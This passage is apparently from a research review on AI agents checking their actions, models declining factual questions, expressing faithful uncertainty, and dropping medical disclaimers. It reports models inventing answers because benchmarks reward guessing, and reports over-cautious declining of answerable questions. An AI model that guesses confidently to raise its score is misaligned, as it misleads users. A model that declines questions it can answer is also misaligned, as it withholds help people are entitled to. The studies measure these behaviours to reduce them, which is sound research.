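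The zero follows from the design, since the model can't write an unlisted name. A listed package may still be the wrong one, or a malicious one if the list includes it. With the constraint, a user who would otherwise have seen a failed installation may get the wrong package without an error. The constraint doesn't cover version numbers, so opencv-python 4.8.0 would pass.

### Looking for reasons not to act

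An agent cannot use a registry to confirm that it is about to pay the right person. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this kind of error with a procedure called BlackSwan, which makes the agent look for evidence against its plan. In the paper's example, an agent has to split a dinner bill among the people who attended. It could confirm the amount and the guest list but miss a message in which one guest cancelled.

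Whenever the agent drafts code that would change something, the program holds the code back and takes the agent through three stages:

1. The agent predicts what the code will accomplish.
2. It lists up to five specific ways in which the prediction could be false. It does this before gathering new evidence, so that it can't adjust its doubts to what it finds.
3. It investigates with up to 50 actions that read data without changing anything. It then marks each doubt as confirmed, dismissed or deferred. A deferred doubt is one that the available evidence can't settle.

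A single confirmed doubt blocks the code, but deferred doubts don't. When code is blocked, the agent writes a replacement, which goes through the same stages. After three rewrites, the program runs the last draft even if the agent has confirmed a doubt about it.

Oh and colleagues tested the procedure mainly on AppWorld, a simulation in which agents carry out requests across nine apps. The table shows how Qwen3.5-27B performed on the 417 harder tasks with its reasoning mode on.

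| Method | Preparation or check | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | None; every action runs at once | 58.4% |
| ACE | The agent receives advice drawn from training tasks | 65.5% |
| ACCORD | The agent looks for evidence that the action is right | 63.5% |
| BlackSwan | The agent looks for evidence that the action is wrong | 84.7% |

No code for ACCORD was publicly available, so Oh and colleagues rebuilt it from its paper. The original paper reports a higher figure, 69.8%, which is still about 15 points below BlackSwan's. With the reasoning mode off, BlackSwan completed 81.5% of the tasks and the best alternative completed 56.3%. BlackSwan also helped three other models, and it raised success in a simulated online shop from 38% to 51%. In a household simulation, the agent already succeeded 98.8% of the time, so there was little room for improvement.

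The researchers changed two features of the procedure to find out where the improvement came from. With the full version, in which the agent first wrote down ways it could be wrong, it completed 81.6% of the harder tasks in this comparison. It completed 76.0% when it instead wrote down conditions that had to hold, and about 73% when it wrote nothing down in advance, whichever kind of evidence it looked for. Looking for objections therefore helped mainly when the agent had written them down first.

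Even the weakest of these variants did better than ACCORD, which reached 69.3%, so something else probably contributed. One candidate is a rule that when the agent drafts code using a function whose documentation it hasn't read, the program makes it read the documentation first.

With its extra checking, BlackSwan completed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many tasks as ReAct on three of the four models, but it cost 1.5 to 9.4 times as much. The gain was smaller on GLM-5.3-Flash, which already did well without the extra checking.

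The agent's most common remaining error was leaving out a required change, which happened about 16 times per 100 tasks. A check on proposed actions can't easily catch these omissions. BlackSwan partly compensates by checking for unfinished work before the agent ends the task. Ambiguous instructions are another weakness, because the agent may raise the same unresolved doubt about every new draft.

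BlackSwan blocked the action that ends a task in 20.7% of the tasks that failed and 2.9% of those that succeeded. A block at that point is a meaningful warning, but about four fifths of the failed tasks ended without one. BlackSwan rejected 54% of all the actions it examined, compared with 8% for ACCORD. That 54% includes both errors and sound actions, so it doesn't show how often the rejections were justified.

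The agent also raised these doubts in response to an instruction to "argue against yourself" before the code runs. The experiment shows that an agent can find many of its own errors when a program makes it check for them, but does not show that it could decide for itself when to check.

### How often agents check without being told

Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, analysed 557 real sessions in which developers used coding agents. The agents consulted documentation in the project's files 1,615 times. About 62% of these consultations were on the agent's own initiative or arose from its current work, and about 10% followed a failure.

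Most of this reading had little to do with checking facts about a library. Instructions for agents and the agents' own working notes accounted for 57% of consultations. Only 2.3% were of API references, which describe a library's functions and how to call them.

A failed command or test gives an agent a clear reason to check something. After 2,034 such failures, the agents first read code in 31% of cases, retried the same action in 20%, read documentation in 5% and asked the user in 0.4%. A retry can be sensible after a network error, so not every retry is a missed check.

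The agents didn't usually run a test right after reading documentation either. They did so within the next three recorded events 0.5% of the time, compared with 2.2% at other points in the same sessions. The difference remained after Gao and Chen adjusted for the stage of the work. They found no recorded case of an agent explicitly checking code against documentation, although agents could have done this in reasoning that wasn't logged.

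None of these figures measures how often agents check when unsure. Gao and Chen inferred what prompted each consultation from the events just before it and had no measure of the agent's uncertainty. They also couldn't see documentation that agents read on websites. An agent that rarely opened a reference file might have remembered correctly or guessed.

There is better evidence that agents check the wrong things. In 53% of ACCORD's failures on AppWorld, the agent never checked the app where the error lay, compared with 11% of BlackSwan's. ACCORD's agents also made fewer new observations, about 0.3 per check compared with 0.8 to 0.9 for BlackSwan. ACCORD's agents were instructed to approve actions by default, so they may have checked too little because of those instructions.

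It is less clear whether agents check too much when left to themselves. The surrounding program caused both the excessive checks in Raj and Sahu's early filter and the extra overhead in BlackSwan. A direct test would give agents access to a registry and compare how often they look up invented versions and equally obscure real ones. It would also need to measure the agent's uncertainty before each lookup.

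## Declining to answer factual questions

Unlike a coding agent, which can look up a package in a registry, a model that answers a factual question from memory has no source to consult. If it doesn't know the answer, it has to guess or decline. Researchers call declining "abstention", and several groups have studied what happens inside a model when it abstains.

### A default that familiarity switches off

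In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to decline to answer by default. They broke the model's internal activity down into "features", patterns that each respond to something recognisable, and traced how the features influenced one another. A group of "can't answer" features became active by default when a user asked a question, but features that responded to well-known people and things suppressed this group.

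When the model was asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar name suppressed its "can't answer" features, and it answered correctly. The name Michael Batkin was unfamiliar, so these features stayed on by default and the model declined to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model claimed that Batkin played chess.

The model is likely to invent an answer when it recognises a name but doesn't know the fact requested. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that his familiar name switched off the model's default of declining to answer, even though it couldn't recall any of his papers. An invented package name such as dotenv-vault-lite, which contains the name of a popular real package, might switch off the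 default in the same way, although Lindsey and colleagues' examples concerned people.

The evidence comes from a few examples in one model, which is now old. The researchers also reported that their tracing method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### When the signal to decline comes too late

Declining may not be the default in other models. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that in ten small open models, a tendency to answer built up first and the signals to decline mostly came later. The models had 3 to 14 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. The researchers used 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, some answerable and some not. The unanswerable questions had no definite answer, asked about something missing from a supplied passage, or needed a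 document that the dataset's creators had removed.

Before a model writes its first token, it gives every possible token a score. The researchers sorted the tokens into those that usually begin an admission of ignorance and all the others, then subtracted the best score in the first group from the best score in the second:

$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{decline}}$$

A positive margin means the model is about to answer. The sign of the margin matched what the models did next in 97.6% of cases. For one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, which made the top answering token about 26 times (*e* to the power 3.25) as probable as the top declining token.

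The margin helped predict whether a question was answerable. In pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, it was higher for the answerable one 81% of the time on average. But it was also positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

To find the components responsible, Nguyen and colleagues gave each one an adjustable gate that could turn its output down or off. They tuned all the gates together so that the margin rose on answerable questions and fell on unanswerable ones. They then repeated the tuning twice, once with added pressure to open every gate and once with added pressure to close every gate. Most gates followed the pressure. The researchers labelled components "commitment-promoting" if their gates stayed open under pressure to close, and "abstention-promoting" if their gates stayed closed under pressure to open.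 Together, the two groups form the commit-abstain circuit, which contained a median of 5.2% of a model's components.

Whether a model eventually answered or declined, its layers pushed it towards answering for the first 80% of their depth. Only after that did the margin drop sharply in the cases where it declined. Amplifying each group of components by up to three times had the following average effects:

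| Components amplified | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 30% |
| Commitment-promoting | 21% | 42% |
| Abstention-promoting | 42% | 20% |

Both changes replaced one kind of mistake with the other and left the total almost the same. Strengthening the tendency to decline in this way reduces misses but adds about as many false alarms.

Switching off the abstention-promoting components made the models answer more often, as expected. But switching off the commitment-promoting components also made them answer more often. Changes from declining to answering (31.7%) far outnumbered changes in the other direction (3.4%). Nguyen and colleagues explain that the commitment-promoting components also help the model tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. If so, their name describes only part of what they do, and the two groups don't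 simply oppose each other.

The circuit's activity was still useful to a separate, small neural network that the researchers trained to decide whether the model should answer. This network was right about 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models' own margins and about 69% for a network that read randomly chosen components. It cut the share of answerable questions that were declined from 32% to 13%. The published averages imply a much smaller fall in the share of unanswerable questions that were answered, from about 30% to 25%, so most of the improvement came from declining fewer answerable questions. The network's advantage over the best existing detector was only about two percentage points.

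Nguyen and colleagues also trained the network on two larger models, of 27 and 35 billion parameters, and it improved on the models' margins for two datasets not used to train it. All these tests used questions that nobody could answer from the information given. The researchers did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, such as a false date for a real event.

### How confidence affects the decision

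In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied what a model does when a question has an answer that the model may not know. They used 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B in four phases, but used only Gemma in the third, which required access to the model's internal activity. They left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it declined only 4% of the questions.

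In the first phase, each model had to choose one of the four options. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave its choice, then rescaled these probabilities to match the model's accuracy on a separate set of questions. GPT-4o chose correctly 63.7% of the time.

In the second phase, the models could also decline to answer. The prompt encouraged caution and warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. GPT-4o answered 30.0% of the questions correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and declined the other 56.6%. Its confidence in the first phase was a far better predictor of which questions it declined than a question's difficulty, its wording or how easily relevant text could be found in Wikipedia.

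The fitted relationship for GPT-4o is approximately:

$$P(\text{decline}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(c-77)/20}}$$

Here *c* is the model's confidence in percent. At 77% confidence, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline, and Kumaran and colleagues call this its implicit threshold. Under the formula, the chance of declining falls gradually as confidence rises, from 73% at 57% confidence to 27% at 97%. Confidence was the best predictor they tested, but it left most of the variation in GPT-4o's decisions unexplained.

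With this caution, GPT-4o gave 229 fewer wrong answers per 1,000 questions than in the first phase, but also 337 fewer right ones. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. If it had picked the same number of questions at random, it would have got about 276 right instead of 300. Its underlying confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than its choices of which questions to answer did, so GPT-4o made poor use of that confidence when deciding whether to answer.

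The third phase tested whether changing the confidence-related activity would change the decision to answer or decline. The researchers selected 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, including 25 where it strongly favoured an answer over declining and 25 where it favoured one only weakly. They averaged Gemma's internal activity over each group and used the difference between the averages as a direction. They then shifted the activity both ways along this direction while Gemma processed 500 other questions.

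Without any push towards low or high confidence, Gemma declined to answer 28.2% of the questions. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. When Gemma did answer, it was right 59.2% of the time under the low-confidence push and 53.7% under the high-confidence one. Across all the questions, it gave right answers to about 20% and wrong answers to about 14% under the low-confidence push, compared with about 50% and 43% under the high-confidence one. The pushes affected how many questions Gemma answered much more than how well it chose which ones to answer.

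A statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from declining towards the real answers, and 26% to a change in how confidence led to a decision. The 67% figure is less informative than it looks, because Gemma's "confidence" in declining was the probability it gave to the option for declining, and the researchers had used that same probability to find the direction. The experiment shows that activity along this direction affects declining, but some of that activity may reflect a general tendency to decline that has little to do with whether Gemma knows the answer.

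For the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a stated threshold, which varied from 0 to 100%. All four models declined more often as the threshold rose, but they didn't follow it exactly. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it declined half the time at a threshold of only 46%. The first version of the instruction had almost no effect on Gemma, so the researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best. A developer can't assume that "decline if less than 70% sure" will have the stated effect, or that two models will respond to it the same way.

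The researchers also checked whether Gemma's decision to decline was affected by anything besides its measured confidence, namely hidden information in its activity about whether its answer was right. They found essentially none, so a model that is confident about something false will tend to answer, as Claude did when asked about Karpathy.

### Why grading can reward guessing

Models may guess partly because of how developers grade them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compared models with students who guess on a hard exam. The group, most of whom worked at OpenAI, set out the argument more fully in a 2026 *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

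During initial training, a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't work out one that it has barely seen. Under simplified assumptions, Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should invent at least about 20% of birthdays at this stage, even if the text contains no errors.

Later training could teach the model to decline instead of guessing, but most popular benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. Guessing on those 40 instead of declining would raise its expected score from 60 to 70.

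| | Always guesses | Declines when it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, declined | 70, 30, 0 | 60, 0, 40 |
| Score if wrong answers cost nothing | 70 | 60 |
| Score if each wrong answer costs 1 point | 40 | 60 |
| Score if each wrong answer costs 3 points | −20 | 60 |

Under the usual grading, the model that invents 30 answers wins. In general, if a wrong answer costs *L* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − *L*(1 − *p*). Declining scores zero, so guessing pays only when:

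$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and declining to answer earns 0. If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model scores better on average by answering whenever it has any chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, answering is better only when the chance of being right is above 50%. A 3-point penalty raises that threshold to 75%.

On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini gets slightly more right than GPT-5-mini, so it ranks higher on accuracy. But o4-mini answers almost everything and is wrong more than three quarters of the time, whereas GPT-5-mini often declines and makes far fewer errors.

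Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce errors on the same questions. The model answers twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they don't, the program around the model declines to answer. The shares of wrong answers below are the score without a penalty minus the published score with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right answers, before and after | Wrong answers, before and after |
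|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The method avoided roughly two to four wrong answers for each right answer lost. That ratio is much better than GPT-4o's in the DeepMind experiment, although the models and question formats differ. All four models still became less accurate by the usual measure, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method.

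The researchers propose "open rubrics", which put the scoring rule in the question itself so that a model can guess when the rule favours guessing and decline when it penalises errors heavily. In the main test, the rule offered credit for declining instead of a penalty for errors. Half a point for declining sets the same 50% confidence threshold for answering as a penalty of 1. When the researchers told GPT-5 about this half point, its score, converted to the penalty scale, rose from 0.05 to 0.18, even without the consistency check. But when the credit for declining was equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero on that scale without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

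Kalai and colleagues acknowledge some problems with the proposal. Users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, so a benchmark that states a confidence threshold may not predict how the model behaves in ordinary use. Sorting replies into right, wrong and declined also leaves no good category for a tentative answer such as "I would guess 1923", which may be the most helpful reply.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores can make a useful method look bad, but it doesn't show how much guessing the usual grading rules cause, because the researchers didn't train models under different rules. Models that face the same public benchmarks already behave very differently. Before the consistency check, Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro only about 1%. Developers evidently have some freedom to train models to be cautious, and Kalai and colleagues note that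 hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. Better grading would probably help, but it can't give a model the ability to recognise which of its answers are doubtful.

### How often newer models decline

At least one prominent benchmark, AA-Omniscience, already penalises guessing. It contains 6,000 difficult questions on subjects including law, health and software. Its main index subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so a wrong answer cancels out a right one. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

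Scores have since risen a lot. In newer results from Artificial Analysis, the company behind the benchmark, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with an index of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its index implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrong and mostly declined the remaining 10%, with perhaps some partly right answers. In an earlier set of the company's results, GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and an index of 20, which implies about 37% wrong and 6% declined or partly right.

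The benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly. It was about two thirds for Fable 5.1 and about 86% for GPT-5.5, but much lower for some older models. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported 28% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, the lowest rate at launch. Fable 5.1 probably gives fewer wrong answers mainly because it knows more. When it doesn't know something, it is still more likely to give a wrong answer than to admit that it doesn't know.

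A low hallucination rate doesn't make a model useful either. In another set of results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that small probably knows few of the answers and declines nearly every question. The benchmark doesn't measure how many declined questions a model would have answered correctly. Measuring that requires a second run in which the model has to answer, as in the first phase of the DeepMind experiment.

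### Scoring restraint instead of accuracy

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, September 2026) takes almost the opposite approach to an accuracy test. It tested 14 models on 3,000 questions that they were unlikely to be able to answer. The questions fell into four equal groups: invented people, places or works; events after the model's training; obscure but real facts; and values blacked out in a supplied document.

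The Epistemic Honesty Quotient combines how often a model declines or hedges, how often it avoids stating a false answer without qualification, and how well its confidence matches its accuracy when it answers. Claude 5 Sonnet scored highest, at 0.81, and GPT-4o mini lowest, at 0.31. Claude 4.5 Haiku declined or hedged most often, on 86% of the questions, compared with 28% for GPT-5.4-mini.

The weights favour caution. Leaving aside the part for matching confidence, a model earns 0.75 for declining or hedging, 0.45 for a correct answer without a hedge and nothing for a wrong one. A model that can answer an obscure question correctly therefore scores higher if it declines. This applied to about 24% of the obscure questions, which the models answered correctly and without qualification. The total score measures restraint on questions chosen to call for it, and gives little indication of whether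 a model declines at the right time.

The document questions are more informative because Şenol and colleagues also tested the same documents with the missing value restored. In 95.8% of the paired questions, the model declined or hedged when the value was missing and gave it correctly when it was present. The other three kinds of question had no similar comparison, so a model could do well on them by declining almost everything.

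Models that did well on the document questions also didn't necessarily do well on others. Amazon's Nova Pro ranked first on the document questions but tenth on questions about invented people and things, while Claude 4 Sonnet ranked eleventh on the document questions and first on the invented ones. A company that wants a model to indicate when a contract doesn't contain a date should test that directly rather than rely on how the model responds to made-up names.

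The exact scores are uncertain because the rule-based program that sorted the replies made errors. Hand labels from two people on 560 replies showed that the program had put the rate of declining or hedging about 14 percentage points too low. Its errors also differed between Claude and the other models, although the four Claude models still took the top four places under the human labels. The researchers switched reasoning off and excluded models that didn't allow this, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length before answering.

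## Whether caveats match the model's own uncertainty

A model that is unsure of a fact can also answer with a caveat, such as "I think it was 1923, but I'm not certain." Yona and colleagues argue that the caveat should reflect the model's own uncertainty. A model that hedges should be likely to give a conflicting answer when asked the same question again, while one that sounds sure should be likely to repeat its answer. They call this faithful uncertainty.

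Faithful uncertainty should be easier to achieve than accuracy, which also depends on facts outside the model. But it doesn't protect users from errors that a model makes consistently. A model that always gives 4.8.0 as a version of opencv-python is faithful if it states the number without a caveat, even though no such release exists. Yona and colleagues call these errors "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can fix them, though checking the package registry would also catch this one.

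### Asking the same question ten times

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) asked OLMo2 13B, a small open model, who directed *Two of Us*. It answered Bruce Beresford. When the prompt also asked it to express uncertainty, it named John Henderson instead, cited IMDb and added that it could not confirm this with absolute certainty.

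To measure whether the first answer was faithful, a researcher could take these steps:

1. Ask the model the same question ten more times, with random sampling on so that the answers can differ.
2. Count the answers that contradict "Bruce Beresford". Suppose there are seven (an invented number). The model's confidence in Beresford is then 1 − 7/10, or 0.3.
3. Estimate how likely a reader would think the original claim was, judging only by its wording. Researchers call this decisiveness and usually have another language model score it. A plain statement scores about 1.
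4. Subtract the gap between the two numbers from 1.

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - |\text{decisiveness} - \text{confidence}|$$

If an answer makes several claims, the researcher averages the gaps. The table shows the formula applied to four possible wordings. The decisiveness values roughly follow the scale that Eikema and colleagues took from research on how people interpret such words.

| Wording | Decisiveness | Faithfulness |
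|---|---|---|
| "Bruce Beresford directed it." | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| "It is likely that Bruce Beresford directed it." | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| "It is possible that Bruce Beresford directed it." | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| "It is unlikely that Bruce Beresford directed it." | 0.25 | 0.95 |

The wording that most faithfully expresses a model's uncertainty is a strange way to answer a question. After training, OLMo2 13B wrote something close to this, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us," but most readers would probably prefer "I don't know."

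The spread of answers also doesn't show why a model is unsure. Several films are called *Two of Us*, so the model might give different names because the question is ambiguous. Yona and colleagues point out that ambiguity and ignorance need different caveats. Here, "It depends which film you mean" would help the user more than "I'm not certain."

To score a model on many questions, researchers usually group its answers into ten levels of confidence and give each level equal weight. A model that always sounds certain then scores about 0.5, provided it has answers at every level. Without the equal weighting, it would score well on any set of questions it happened to answer consistently.

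A model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence can score above 0.5, although Yona and colleagues and Eikema and colleagues both describe 0.5 as the score of such a model. If a model put "possibly" before every answer, its decisiveness would always be about 0.5, the gap between its decisiveness and its confidence would average 0.25, and it would score 0.75, even though its caveats would be as uninformative as a standard disclaimer. A model's score can therefore rise just because it hedges more, even if it doesn't hedge the answers it is less sure of.

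### How well the wording matches

Yona and colleagues report that current leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on ten datasets and took 20 extra samples for each question. Two of the models were closed, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the rest were open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

When the prompt didn't mention uncertainty, average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. The models often gave no caveats, even when their answers varied a lot. The researchers tried four short instructions to express uncertainty. With the best instruction for each model and dataset, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. The researchers chose the best instruction after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose one in advance would probably do slightly worse.

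Liu and colleagues also checked whether each model sounded less certain on datasets where its answers were less consistent, and found a statistically significant correlation for only two of the 16 models. Together with the scores, this suggests that the instructions made models hedge more without making them much better at choosing what to hedge. Some of the mismatch may be measurement error, since the model that scored the wording agreed only moderately with human ratings (correlations of 0.64 to 0.68).

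### Improving the match with prompts and training

More elaborate prompts helped a little. Liu and colleagues tried twelve strategies, such as worked examples and step-by-step instructions, on five models. The better strategies raised a model's average by up to about 0.08, but none worked well everywhere.

The researchers' own method, MetaFaith, has a language model write instructions that tell the target model to reflect on its confidence and include any doubt in its answer. It improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred its answers 83% of the time to those the model gave when simply asked to express uncertainty.

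Methods designed to match a model's confidence to its accuracy don't necessarily make its wording more faithful. Two of them reduced the faithfulness scores of four models to between 0.10 and 0.29. These figures are hard to interpret. The lowest possible score is about 0.25 when a model has answers at every level of confidence, so some of the averages probably cover only a few levels.

Eikema and colleagues instead trained a model to hedge. For each of 5,654 questions, they sampled ten answers from the model, measured how far each answer agreed with the others, and had a second model add a matching hedge. They then trained the original model on its own hedged answers, so the training examples reflected that model's uncertainty.

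| Model | Ordinary prompt | Asked to express uncertainty | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| OLMo2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| OLMo2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

These are large gains, although a model that hedged every answer with "possibly" could also score about 0.75. The trained model's hedges varied, at least in the published examples. It called Woody Allen "very likely" to have directed *Anything Else*, which he did, and Elsley "unlikely" to have directed *Two of Us*. OLMo2 13B's improvement also appeared on two other sets of questions, and the model's accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

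A developer who later taught the model new facts would need to replace the training examples, but this takes little compute for models this small. Eikema and colleagues needed about 15 hours to generate the examples and two and a half hours to train each model on one graphics processor.

### Whether decisions follow stated confidence

For a supervising program, whether a model acts on its doubt might matter more than how it words that doubt. In their experiment on declining to answer, Kumaran and colleagues also asked each model to rate its confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions. They showed it each answer in a separate prompt and had it choose one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

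In all four models, these ratings helped predict which questions the model would decline when it had that option, even after the researchers accounted for the probability the model had given its answer. But the ratings were worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that each measure captures only part of the model's internal confidence, which also affects whether it declines.

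The models gave their ratings separately from their decisions, so the experiment doesn't show that stating doubt makes a model act on it. It also covers only the choice between answering a quiz question and declining, not answers given with a caveat.

### More reasoning can mean more confidence in wrong answers

Mei, Zhang and colleagues asked four reasoning models to state their confidence from 0 to 100 (*Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Findings of EACL, 2026). The models often gave figures above 85 for wrong answers. The researchers could also set the amount of reasoning to low, medium or high for two of the models, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

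The researchers measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right. They looked separately at questions that a model got wrong at all three levels of effort, where the calibration error equals the average stated confidence because no answers were right. This error rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude from low to high effort.

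Averaged across all questions, more reasoning improved calibration because it produced more right answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% and calibration error fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy rose only slightly and calibration error rose by more. Longer reasoning can help a model solve a physics problem, but it can't supply a date the model never learned.

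o3-mini's confidence may still be as informative as it was before the 7-point rise. If its confidence in right answers rose by as much, the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers would stay the same. The higher confidence might even be more faithful in Yona and colleagues' sense. Mei and colleagues suggest that on hard questions, longer reasoning makes the model settle on its most likely answer. If it would then give the same wrong answer more often when asked again, its higher confidence would match its behaviour but still mislead the user.

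Reviewing the reasoning sometimes made a model's stated confidence more accurate. In one example, a model gave 1961 as the year Jasper Johns commissioned a work from Richard Serra, with 75% confidence. The right answer was 1969. A new session that checked the reasoning for flaws found that the date was based on guesses from the artists' biographies and lowered the confidence to 20%. Similar reviews improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident. Asking a model to find flaws helped more than neutrally asking it to reconsider, much as BlackSwan's agents did better when they looked for objections to their plans.

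All four models date from late 2024 or early 2025. Yona and colleagues cite other research in which reasoning models were better at expressing their confidence than models that don't reason first, so the effect of reasoning may depend on the model and the task.

### Doubt that stays in the reasoning

A reasoning model might write "I'm not sure, maybe he was born in Ohio" while thinking, then tell the user that he was born in Ohio. There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. Xu (2026), in *Can You Trust What I Think?*, studied a related question using biographies written by five small and mid-sized DeepSeek models. A language model labelled each factual sentence in the models' reasoning as high certainty, low certainty or speculation, and Xu checked which facts reached the finished biography.

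Facts that the models had treated as certain were the most likely to appear in the biography, but doubtful and speculative facts appeared only slightly less often. Xu calls these results preliminary and gives no figures in the two-page report. Xu also didn't test whether doubtful facts kept their hedges, so the results can't show how many caveats disappeared.

The doubt in the reasoning was still somewhat useful. In models with at least 8 billion parameters, facts stated with more certainty were more often correct. Removing facts that rested on doubtful reasoning could make the biographies more accurate, though shorter. A small classifier predicted whether a fact was true most accurately when given both the fact and the matching reasoning. But when the original model checked its own facts, the full reasoning was more likely to mislead it than to help. An overseer with access to the reasoning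 may therefore do better using a separate program to check it.

### Medical disclaimers

"I am an AI and can't give medical advice" is a standard disclaimer about the kind of system answering. Developers can add or remove such disclaimers for legal or commercial reasons, so a change in their frequency doesn't necessarily mean that the model's uncertainty has changed.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted statements that the model was not a medical professional as disclaimers, but not advice to consult a doctor. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for those from 2024 and 0.97% for those from 2025.

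GPT-3.5 Turbo added disclaimers to 80.7% of its answers on mental health but only 0.3% of those on medication safety. It seems unlikely that the model was so much surer of its medication answers, so the difference probably reflects how OpenAI trained it to handle each topic.

Sharma and colleagues also showed models 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and skin images. They report that disclaimers fell from 19.6% of answers in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The second figure doesn't fit their results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which added disclaimers to between 26% and 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image. A simple average of the four 2025 models would be about 10%, which is still a fall but a much smaller one.

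Sharma and colleagues leave the link between disclaimers and uncertainty for future research, though two patterns in the image results could suggest one. Models with more accurate diagnoses gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64), but they may also be newer models whose developers had removed disclaimers. Models also gave more disclaimers for images with worrying findings, but a worrying finding isn't necessarily uncertain, since a tumour can be obvious.

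A more direct test is whether disclaimers accompany worse answers. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested both models on ten fictional eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, the share of potentially harmful answers to a case had almost no correlation with the share that carried a disclaimer. Ten cases are too few to rule out a weak link, but a user could not have relied on the disclaimers to spot the potentially harmful answers.

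Disclaimers can also change when a company updates its product. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* found that chatbots' warnings and refusals clustered by date and by chatbot. The researchers concluded that these responses depended more on changes to the chatbots than on the patient's complaint.

Other measurements show that models still give disclaimers. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of low back pain that included ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, found disclaimers in 207 of 250 answers to text questions (83%) but only 14 of 50 answers about images (28%). ChatGPT 5 Plus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 Expert gave none with images.

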